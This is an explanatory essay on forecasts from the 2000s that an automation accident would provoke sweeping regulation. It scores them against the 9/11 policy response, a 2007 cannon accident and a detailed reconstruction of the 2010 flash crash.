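# Forecasts from the 2000s that an automation accident would trigger sweeping regulation, and how they turned out

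## What counts as an automation accident and as sweeping regulation

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous computer systems should behave and how engineers could build them to behave that way. In the 2000s, several writers in this small field forecast that an autonomous system would soon cause a disaster and that governments would respond with sweeping regulation. One forecast compared this reaction to the response to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Three later events can be used to test these forecasts. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while computers did much of the trading. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

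Many people still reason the same way about artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay that disputes the idea, they assume governments will not act on society-wide AI risks until a system goes rogue and causes a disaster like Chernobyl or 9/11. Earlier automation failures provide some of the little evidence available on whether such a disaster would make a government act.

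### Five claims in one forecast

"A disaster, then a crackdown" sounds like one prediction, but it contains five:

- A disaster of the right kind happens.
- It happens within the time the forecaster gave.
- The public and officials blame the machine, and not only the person at the controls or the company's managers.
- The political response is large.
- The response lasts.

A forecaster can be right about the accident and wrong about the politics, so a bare verdict of "true" or "false" throws away most of the information. The probabilities also multiply. Take some invented ones: a 90% chance that a disaster happens in time, a 50% chance that people then blame the machine, a 30% chance of a large response if they do, and a 50% chance that a large response lasts. The whole forecast then has a probability of

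0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0675,

or about 7%. Making the disaster certain raises the figure only to 7.5%. Doubling the chance of a large response raises it to 13.5%. On numbers like these, knowing a great deal about machines helps a forecaster very little, because most of the doubt lies in how people react.

Each probability assumes that the earlier claims have already come true, so the calculation does not require the claims to be independent. They do depend on one another, because a disaster that kills thousands will do more to move a legislature than one that kills a single person. Such disasters are also rarer, so a forecaster who has them in mind should raise the later probabilities and lower the 90%. Repeated accidents make a response more likely. If three accidents each had a 7.5% chance of leading to a large and lasting response, independently of the others, the chance that at least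 one would do so would be about 21%.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on incidents that might turn governments against building superintelligent AI, uses a longer list of conditions. The event must be likely, come early enough, make a visceral impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. They must attribute it to AI and react with hostility to further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. The hostility condition matters for scoring. A display of vastly better drone software, one of the essay's examples, might persuade armed forces to invest more in AI. Even an enormous response of that kind would count against a forecast of regulation.

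### What the terms mean

An *automation accident* is harm for which a system acting without moment-to-moment human direction was a main cause. The system need not learn or reason, so harm caused by a program that sells shares by fixed rules can count. A cyberattack in which criminals use an AI tool does not count, however capable the tool, because people intended the harm. The phrase "a main cause" is necessarily loose because investigators of large accidents usually find several causes, some of them human.

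*Attribution* is the judgement that the public and officials reach about what or who caused an accident. It may differ from what the engineers find, but it is what matters politically. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that AI need not actually be responsible, as long as people believe it is. People may also blame the wrong target. The essay suggests that if armed police robots confronted a crowd, people might blame the manufacturer and the police department rather than the AI development that made the robots possible.

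The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a sudden, visible, harmful event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, recount how Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997 to events that are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal possible harm to a definable place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. The COVID-19 pandemic fits the definition poorly despite its many deaths, because it came on slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it had no particular location.

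A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. The idea is also Kingdon's, and it rests on three "streams" that develop mostly independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream as the one in which people come to recognise a situation as something policymakers need to address. The policy stream holds the proposed solutions, and the politics stream consists of party strengths, interest groups and the national mood. A disaster affects the problem stream, but attention can fade before any law passes if nobody has a proposal ready or the parties are deadlocked. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings as events that dominate the agenda but seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

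Writers on AI use *warning shot* in incompatible ways. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a definition under which a warning shot is a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. A contributor to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, insists on the military sense, in which no harm occurs. The same contributor objects that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, since people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor, easily patched bug.

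A more workable definition is an AI incident short of catastrophe that *could* persuade people to act against larger AI risks. Like Birkland's "potential", "could" allows for incidents that persuade nobody, so the record includes failures as well as successes.

*Sweeping regulation* is new binding law, or new official powers, covering a whole class of technology rather than only the product or firm involved in the accident. A recall of one car model doesn't count, nor does an industry pledge. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska, counts because, as AI Impacts notes, it phased in double hulls for oil tankers generally. *Rollback* is the later repeal, weakening, delay or non-enforcement of a rule that officials adopted after an accident.

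### The response yardstick

Five measures make it possible to compare the responses to very different accidents.

| Measure | What to record | Small response | Large response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days from the event to the first binding action | Years, or never | Days or weeks |
| Legal force | The strongest instrument in use: voluntary step, agency rule or statute | Voluntary step | Statute |
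| Breadth | Who has to comply: one firm, a sector, or everyone who builds or runs autonomous systems | One firm | All autonomous systems |
| Cost to industry | Money, delay and lost business that the new rules impose | Negligible | Large enough to change what firms build or sell |
| Survival | What remains after five years, and what remains today | Repealed or unenforced | In force and in use |

Speed should also be measured by the number of days to the first statute, because an emergency order can be issued within hours and lapse within a week. Legal force does not determine breadth, since a legislature can pass a statute about a single product and an agency can write a rule for an entire sector. The cost measure excludes the lawsuits and lost sales that a firm would have faced after the accident even without new regulation.

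For every measure, the hard part is deciding what the accident caused. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979, no new US nuclear plant began construction for decades. But AI Impacts notes that safety regulation was already tightening and many planned plants were already no longer going ahead. Crediting the accident with the entire halt therefore overstates its effect. Counting new laws has a similar weakness because, according to DeLeo and colleagues, many policies that follow disasters do little more than send additional money to existing institutions.

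### The top of the scale: the US response to 9/11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were not an automation accident, because people planned them and Americans did not have to debate whether a machine was to blame. They are useful as a benchmark only for the size of the response, which far exceeded the minimum for sweeping regulation. The Oil Pollution Act meets that minimum, but a forecaster who invoked 9/11 was predicting a much larger response.

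The first binding orders came within two days of the attacks. The government had closed civilian airspace, and WTOP's *TSA is 20 years old, and BWI Marshall plays a big role* (2022) dates the order reopening it to 13 September. President George W. Bush later signed three major statutes: the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001 (45 days after the attacks), the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001 (69 days), and the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002 (440 days).

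The Patriot Act reached well outside aviation. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, describes two of its most disputed powers. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target from one phone to another. Section 215 let investigators in foreign intelligence cases ask a court to order production of "any tangible thing", and it lowered the standard they had to meet. Before the act, they could demand business records only from common carriers, providers of public accommodation, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

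The aviation act replaced private contractors with federal employees as airport screeners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the Senate passed its version by 100 votes to 0 30 days after the attacks, and the House passed a rather different one on 1 November. The two chambers then settled whether screeners should be government employees. The final act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners into all but five US commercial airports. Airports had 60 days to arrange for screening all checked bags or matching them to passengers. Congress moved quickly partly because government auditors had criticised airport screening in 2000 and members were already frustrated by long delays in carrying out earlier security laws.

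Congress took longer to pass the Homeland Security Act, which Bush had proposed in June 2002. The House passed it by 295 to 132 and the Senate by 90 to 9, according to Deseret News (2026). According to Gold (2002), in *Summary of Department of Homeland Security Legislation*, the act merged 22 agencies and 170,000 employees into one department, the largest federal reorganisation since the creation of the Department of Defense in the 1940s.

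9/11 is hardest to use as a benchmark for cost, because taxpayers and travellers bore so much of it. An anniversary article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, compares actual homeland security budgets with what they would have been had they grown by 3% a year from 2001. The excess through 2017 comes to nearly $1 trillion in 2025 dollars, or more than $800 billion if the assumed growth is 5%. Longer airport queues add more than $300 billion by the author's rough estimate, which is among the figures the author considers least certain. Airlines did face new charges. The Senate's aviation bill would have had them pay $2.50 per boarding passenger, while the House preferred a fee on passengers, with a further charge on airlines if that fell short. But the Bush administration also set aside $500 million to help pay for stronger cockpit doors. After an accident caused by a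 commercial product, the total cost could well be much smaller and the product's makers could pay a larger share of it.

Five years after the attacks, the new agency and the new department were both in place, and Congress had extended the disputed surveillance powers to the end of 2009. A review at that point would have found no significant rollback. Liu describes repeated extensions of the powers, the 2013 press reports that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk, a one-day lapse in June 2015, and a renewal with new limits. The powers expired on 15 March 2020, and a year later Congress had still not restored them. As the Department of Justice told two senators in a letter, the law returned to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before Bush signed the Patriot Act, with exceptions for older investigations.

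A legal power can expire with little change in practice. Section 702, a 2008 power to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing orders and directives continue until their own expiry dates, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that week that collection would continue under the yearly court authorisation.

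The two institutions have lasted better than the surveillance powers. According to TSA's *How We Began*, TSA moved into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and it still screens passengers. The department had a budget of about $31 billion in its first full year, and Rowland (2026), in *25 years after 9/11*, reports that the Trump administration wants $118 billion for 2027. Most of that money goes to work other than preventing terrorism, such as immigration enforcement, customs and disaster response. In 2025 the department cancelled $18.5 million in grants from its own prevention centre. Judging whether an institution has survived therefore means checking both whether it still exists and whether it still does the job Congress created it to do.

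## What forecasters said between 2000 and 2009

In September 2007, the technology news site CNET ran a piece called "A call for machine morality". According to a one-sentence summary, the piece included a forecast that an autonomous system would cause a disaster within a few years and that the political response would be on a par with the response to 9/11. The summary does not name the forecaster.

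The likely source is Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics who had earlier founded and run two computer consulting companies. This is an inference from where he was that month and what he published soon afterwards. *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity*, an announcement from the technology think tank IEET, lists him as a speaker at the 2007 Singularity Summit. The conference, held in San Francisco over the weekend of 8 September, was about machines that might surpass human intelligence. BioEdge's news item on the conference, *Is Your Toaster a Moral Agent?*, describes his talk about "artificial moral agents", computer systems that can take moral considerations into account. A year later, he and a co-author published a very similar disaster forecast in a book.

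Other coverage of the conference does not confirm the attribution. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on about a dozen speakers for the magazine Reason and mentioned neither Wallach nor a coming disaster. This omission is only weak evidence against the attribution to Wallach, since Bailey was writing about superhuman AI and had little reason to include a warning about ordinary computer systems.

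"A few years" is inexact. If it means up to five years, the deadline was September 2012, so the 2010 flash crash came in time, but the Uber death and both Boeing crashes came more than five years late. Those later accidents can still be used to test the political half of the forecast, because they show how governments respond to roughly this kind of disaster.

### Disaster and politics in *Moral Machines*

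Wallach's co-author was Colin Allen, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Indiana University. The two had been more guarded a year before the CNET piece. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) told an audience of engineers "we're not futurists" and expected the benefits of autonomous machines to outweigh the drawbacks. They pointed out that industrial robots had already injured and killed people. They also noted that rail workers and many passengers distrusted driverless trains, which London Underground had first tested in 1964. They thought operators could overcome some of this resistance by running the trains and building up a safety record.

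Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in November 2008, with a 2009 copyright date. In a sentence on page 4, quoted in Philosophy Now's review, Wallach and Allen predicted that within a few years a computer would cause a "catastrophic incident" by acting on a decision that no person had supervised. On the same five-year reading, the forecast ran until November 2013. The quoted sentence does not predict how governments would react.

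*Moral Machines* also includes a scenario for such an incident, set in 2012, in which cascading blackouts hit the US East Coast, according to Yale Scientific's review. The book describes a real precedent, the 2003 US blackout. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its account, in which control systems at power plants began shutting down and left people almost no time to intervene.

The reviewer found it odd to use a power grid in an argument about robots. Wallach and Allen had coined the word "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and software, and the reviewer thought such a broad category distorted the subject. It also makes the forecast easier to fulfil, because a blackout, a trading failure or a misfiring weapon would all qualify. A forecast limited to walking, talking robots would have taken much longer to come true.

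The last chapter covers politics in a section called "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate". Wallach read from it at a colloquium in December 2008, and Wallach (2010) includes the reading. The authors wrote that legislatures will probably face calls to limit research on advanced AI, or even to "ban outright" the building of such systems, long before they consider giving robots rights.

This forecast concerns only demands, so it could come true even if a legislature rejected every one. The paper did not predict that any law would pass, how soon, or how many companies it would bind. In this passage, it attributed the demands to public confusion, anxiety and fear about how future technologies might change human identity and community, not to an accident. It also expressed concern that lawmakers would struggle to separate real social problems from speculative ones.

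The disaster and the political pressure appear in different parts of the book, and these passages do not present the pressure as a result of the disaster. The CNET summary joins the two and adds a comparison with 9/11. If Wallach was the source, the book's claims about politics were far more cautious than his spoken ones.

In a post on their blog a month before publication, Wallach and Allen (2008) called it "just a matter of time" until a computer or robot made a decision that caused a human disaster. This version of the forecast has no deadline, so the passage of time cannot prove it wrong. They also assessed six ways to keep robots from harming people. The first was to make sure that machines never face decisions with unpredictable consequences. They gave it an "extremely low" chance of success because it would require an immediate halt to the development of computers and robots, and because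 consumers, industry and governments all wanted more capable machines. "The commercial and military imperatives make this train hard to derail," they wrote. They expected a disaster but doubted that anyone would stop the technology. That view is compatible with new safety rules but hard to reconcile with a ban.

### The 2006 survey of internet experts

A survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University is a better guide to opinion beyond this small field. For *The Future of the Internet II*, Anderson and Rainie (2006) surveyed 742 people between 30 November 2005 and 4 April 2006, asking them to agree or disagree with seven scenarios for 2020. In one, automated systems had removed people so completely from activities such as surveillance and security that technology "beyond our control" created dangers and dependencies. Nobody would recognise these until they were impossible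 to reverse.

Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% did not answer. The researchers emailed known internet experts, who invited colleagues, and also approached members of several technology organisations. Because the sample was not random, the researchers could not calculate a margin of error, and the figures describe only the people who replied.

The scenario does not mention regulation, and its dangers go unnoticed until too late, which is almost the opposite of a focusing event. The 42% who agreed with it therefore should not be counted as expecting a disaster followed by a crackdown. Not all of the 54% who disagreed expected automation to be safe. According to the Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, which reproduces many of the written answers, a good number of the engineers and computer scientists in this group objected to the words "impossible to reverse".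 Glenn Ricart, a member of the Internet Society's board, expected nearly complete automation of surveillance and security, with unintended consequences that might "endanger or take human life", but thought people would be able to reverse them.

Many of those who disagreed trusted people to keep control. David Clark of MIT thought society would remain able to regulate automated systems. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, said no computer could stop somebody from pulling out its plug. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University said that automating the work of telephone operators had not produced the dangers in the scenario. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario the "AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away.

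Many who agreed worried about complexity. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union wrote that people barely understood how failures spread through existing networks, and that the science was advancing more slowly than the desire to install new systems. The writer Howard Rheingold pointed to power grids, which were already too complex to control predictably at all times and so suffered periodic large failures. Elle Tracy, a consultant, blamed the software industry for giving testing and bug fixing a lower priority than programming skill. Arent Greve, a Norwegian professor, gave one of the few numerical estimates, about a 30% chance of a milder version of the scenario that would still be bad enough to cause injustice.

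Sean Mead, an internet consultant, came close to predicting that accidents would lead to regulation. Mead compared problems caused by autonomous technology to germs that provoke an immune response. The initial damage would lead to safeguards that protected people from lasting harm. Mead did not say whether governments, companies or engineers would install them, so the prediction would also hold if firms fixed their products and no law changed. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, wrote by contrast that people always have control but often choose to give it up, and that legislators and courts were increasingly permitting surveillance and tracking systems that seemed dangerous.

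Experts were more likely to predict a disaster caused by a deliberate attack. In an earlier survey, published in January 2005, the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that 66% expected at least one devastating attack on computer networks or the US power grid within ten years, while 11% disagreed and another 7% challenged the prediction. The two surveys used different statements and somewhat different groups of people, so the gap between this 66% and the later survey's 42% is only suggestive. Such an attack would also not be an automation accident, so even a correct forecast of one would not be evidence of how people respond when a machine fails on its own.

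### Trading, cars, aircraft and licences for AI

A few people wrote about the machines that later caused trouble. In the 2006 survey, Henry Potts of University College London remarked that stock market traders' use of standard decision-making software had already caused effects that nobody planned or wanted. Potts expected more such effects from automated control, but gave no date and did not mention regulation. In the 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach thought that computers were most likely to harm a number of people through power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons.

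*Moral Machines* focused on lawsuits when it discussed cars. It borrowed an example from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. If computers drove half the cars in the United States and annual road deaths fell from about 42,000 to 31,000, the companies selling the cars might still face 10,000 lawsuits over deaths blamed on the robot drivers.

Wallach and Allen did not think this would overwhelm the industry. They compared it to a new drug that saves many heart patients but kills some others through side effects. The maker gets sued, some of the cases have merit, and existing law and insurance deal with the claims. They expected robot makers to rely on the same law and insurance, and to petition legislatures for further laws to help manage their liability. Accidents would then lead to legislation that protects the companies. Such a law could score well on the legal-force measure in the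 response yardstick while costing the industry almost nothing.

The nearest thing to a forecast about aircraft came from Alejandro Pisanty, a board member of the internet-address organisation ICANN. He joked in the 2006 survey that engineers had better start putting hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes and simple overrides into automated cars. He was mocking the scenario as a "dysfunctional universe", so the remark was not a serious prediction, though it looks perceptive in light of the Boeing crashes. He did allow that the scenario might come true for several types of applications.

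James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed the think tank IEET, had the most detailed ideas about regulation. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the same Singularity Summit, Hughes (2007) noted that people need a licence to drive a car and suggested that something as dangerous, such as an advanced expert system, might need one too. Hughes also suggested that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligent systems above a certain level, and that people might need to discuss banning some technologies. Hughes cited the Wassenaar Arrangement as an existing model. Under this 1996 agreement, some 40 countries restricted trade in items including cryptographic software and supercomputers.

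Hughes proposed these measures but did not predict that any government would adopt them, or that a disaster would prompt one to. They are relevant to the theory of policy windows, which requires somebody to have a solution ready before the disaster comes. Hughes had an outline of one in 2007, but no bill, agency or definition of which systems would need a licence. Bailey objected at the time that governments can themselves be dangerous owners of powerful AI, and that no licensing system seems likely to stop every determined person from building it in secret.

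### The cannon accident of October 2007

The first possible test came in October 2007, about a month after the CNET piece, when a South African army cannon "went haywire", as Wallach and Allen put it in their 2008 post, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. They described the weapon as robotic and semi-autonomous. The second of their six safety strategies was to keep computers from controlling dangerous weapons, and they used the accident to dismiss that strategy as "too late".

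This accident fits the definition of an automation accident if the gun's control system aimed or fired without an order. If a mechanical part broke, it was an ordinary weapons accident with an advanced weapon. Wallach and Allen gave the deaths one sentence and did not say which happened.

If it does count, a machine killed nine people well within the forecaster's time limit, and at least two specialists blamed the machine. A year later, those specialists reported no law or treaty in response. They wrote that it "may not be too late" to restrict which weapons robots carry or where armies use them, and that military planners were very interested in robotic soldiers as a way to reduce human deaths.

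Two and a half years after the accident, the Pentagon still wanted more autonomy in its equipment. Wallach and Allen (2010) linked to a Defense Department memorandum of 29 March 2010 in which Ashton Carter, then an under secretary, told a task force to look for "new opportunities for more aggressive applications of autonomy". The memorandum is not evidence of what South Africa did about its own guns.

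The accident was a weak test in other ways. It killed nine people, far fewer than the thousands killed on 9/11, and both the victims and the machine belonged to an army. People expect weapons to be dangerous, and armed forces have more control than a car maker over what the public learns about an accident. The aftermath therefore counts against the idea that *any* fatal machine failure will bring sweeping regulation, but it is much weaker evidence about what would follow a disaster that kills many civilians.

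### How few forecasts there were

Set out by what each person actually predicted, the record is thin.

| Source | Date | Harm predicted | Time limit | Political response predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET piece | September 2007 | Disaster caused by an autonomous system | A few years | On a par with 9/11 |
| *Moral Machines*, page 4 | November 2008 | Catastrophe from a computer's unsupervised decision | A few years | None stated |
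| *Moral Machines*, last chapter | November 2008 | None required | Before any debate on robot rights | Demands for limits or bans |
| Wallach and Allen's blog | October 2008 | Human disaster | None | None stated |
| Pew and Elon scenario | 2005–2006 | Unnoticed, irreversible dangers | 2020 | None stated |
| Sean Mead's survey answer | 2005–2006 | Some initial damage | None of Mead's own | Safeguards of an unstated kind |

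Only the CNET piece includes a disaster, a deadline and a very large political response. If the inference about its source is right, Wallach contributed to four of the six entries, so those four are not independent judgements. The record doesn't show that experts of the 2000s generally expected a political reaction as large as the one after 9/11.

People at the Singularity Summit often forecast when superhuman AI would arrive, but rarely what a legislature would do about an accident. Bailey reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected superhuman AI before 2030. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought it would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five.

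Selection can distort a record this small. Forecasts that resemble a later event are more likely to be quoted, as Pisanty's joke about aeroplanes might be, while those that resemble none are forgotten. People who expected no disaster, or one that politicians would ignore, seldom had a reason to write about it. The Pew and Elon survey is valuable because the researchers put the same statement to every respondent and recorded the 54% who disagreed. Even so, researchers do not always check predictions later. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight topics from four such surveys about life in 2020, and autonomous technology was not among them.

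Wallach and Allen also had a reason to warn of an imminent catastrophe. They wanted engineers to build moral decision-making into machines, and the warning made that work seem urgent. Their forecast can therefore be read partly as an argument for action, though that doesn't make it insincere.

Nor was the disaster half especially daring, given how broadly Wallach and Allen defined the machines involved. They had already cited the 2003 blackout and the 2007 cannon accident. Counting both as qualifying events gives roughly two in the five years before the book appeared, or 0.4 a year. If such events arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is

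1 − e^(−0.4 × 4) ≈ 0.80,

or about 80%. The rate is probably too high, because the count starts with a blackout that the authors had chosen as an example. Halving it still gives about 55%. A forecaster could have come out right about the disaster simply by noticing how often automated systems had already failed, without any special insight into robots. The same evidence would not have helped with the political claim, because neither example had produced anything like the response to 9/11.

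### What Wallach and Allen said later

The flash crash of May 2010 was an obvious event for the authors to claim as fulfilling their forecast, since Wallach had named financial networks as a likely source of harm only a year before. In the surviving text of their blog posts from the rest of that month, they mentioned neither the crash nor their forecast. They wrote instead about drones, a kitchen robot with a knife and the security of car computers, and twice about the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which they called a "cautionary tale about what we can expect from technology".

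Wallach and Allen had a second opportunity to comment in August 2012, the year they had chosen for their blackout scenario, when an automated trading program flooded the US stock market with millions of orders. They posted only a link to the news report and a short extract (Wallach and Allen, 2012).

By then the two men were stressing different political dangers. In an article they announced on the blog in January 2012, Wallach argued that compromising on safety invites crises, and that the reaction to a disaster can hold back technological progress "in irrational ways". This is closer to the CNET forecast than the quoted parts of *Moral Machines* are, because it connects disasters to an excessive response. But Wallach described only a possibility, and gave no date or size. Allen had written in The New York Times at the end of 2011 that prohibitionists might succeed in some areas, perhaps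 with robot weapons, but would not stop autonomous machines from spreading into homes, care for the elderly and public spaces. Wallach and Allen could both be right if a disaster slowed one industry while the others carried on.

Wallach's next big forecast was broader and had a longer deadline. In a 2015 Carnegie Council talk on his new book, *A Dangerous Master*, he predicted that social disruptions, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would "increase dramatically over the next 20 years". He said he hoped the prediction would encourage people to prove him wrong. The forecast is very hard to score because it covers everything from synthetic biology to AI and runs until 2035. If the crises fail to appear, Wallach could also reasonably say that the warning had worked.

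There was still little sign of settled regulation when Shelton (2016) introduced an interview with Wallach. Semi-autonomous machines were already working in the armed forces, factories and hospitals, and Shelton treated the principles that should guide them as an open question.

In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach*, the interviewer called the observations in Wallach's 2015 book *A Dangerous Master* "prescient", which is praise for the book and its general concerns. Wallach was more critical of the project behind *Moral Machines*. Introducing a conversation with Allen, Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, he said that nobody had seriously tried to develop a machine capable of moral judgements until the recent arrival of Delphi, a program Allen had pointedly critiqued in writing.

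## The 2010 flash crash and the market rules that followed

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 came 32 months after the CNET forecast, early enough to test both the forecast's deadline and its prediction about the political response. Nobody died, and most share prices recovered within about half an hour.

Two US agencies investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days and a final report after almost five months. The sequence below follows an edited summary of the final report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), except where another source is named.

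### What happened on 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also becoming scarce in the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Orders waiting to buy E-Minis fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

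At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the preliminary report had already identified one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51.

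The company used a computer program to make the sale instead of hiring a broker or entering the orders by hand. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

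Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If the same few firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to own any.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers of the E-Mini contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-Mini's price fell 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to $58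 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between nearly identical assets, carried the fall into the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares, or funds that track the same index. IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets, put E-Mini volume between 2:45 and 2:50 at eight times that of the main index fund, after adjusting for contract size. Most traders took this as a clear sign that futures were driving share prices down.

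At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades until it reopens with an auction. Some buyers came back, and prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold roughly 40,000 more after the pause, finishing at about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. The order's size alone cannot explain the crash, because the market absorbed more than half of the order once buyers had returned.

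The worst disruption in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some firms switched to manual trading and could not keep up, and a significant number left the market.

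Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that no one was ever expected to accept. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, posted them because they had to quote prices at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

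By about 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indexes closed about 3% down. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that polices US brokers, cancelled every trade made at 60% or more away from the pre-crash price. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the pre-crash price got no money back.

### The dispute over the cause

The official report blamed a combination of a large automated order that ignored price, fast trading that inflated volume, and the simultaneous withdrawal of many firms. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Daly, a columnist for a financial technology magazine, instead blamed one badly timed order from a trader who did not know how thin the market was, and wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that it "could have happened to anyone".

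Four economists examined the role of high-frequency traders using records of every E-Mini transaction. In a draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) has a narrower main finding. The economists sorted trading accounts by their behaviour on 3, 4 and 5 May, then compared each group's second-by-second buying and selling with price changes on the day of the crash. When prices fell, the relationship between trading and price changes stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers.

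This makes the crash harder to blame on a malfunction. The high-frequency firms' computers were behaving as they did on any other day, when they also held small positions. Together, the fast and slow intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the sale was for 75,000. They had never been able to absorb an order of that size, but this had not mattered on quieter days.

Kirilenko and colleagues disclose that the official report's account of the E-Mini relied partly on an early version of their analysis, and that all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The paper and the report should therefore not count as two independent findings. They also list researchers who examined other factors. Menkveld and Yueshen suggested that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the index fund may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order patterns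 in the hours before the crash. The data company Nanex disputed that the fund company had sold aggressively at all, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available.

In April 2015, British police arrested a trader, Navinder Sarao, as a suspect in the crash at the request of the United States. Sarao traded US futures from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. He was charged with "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*.

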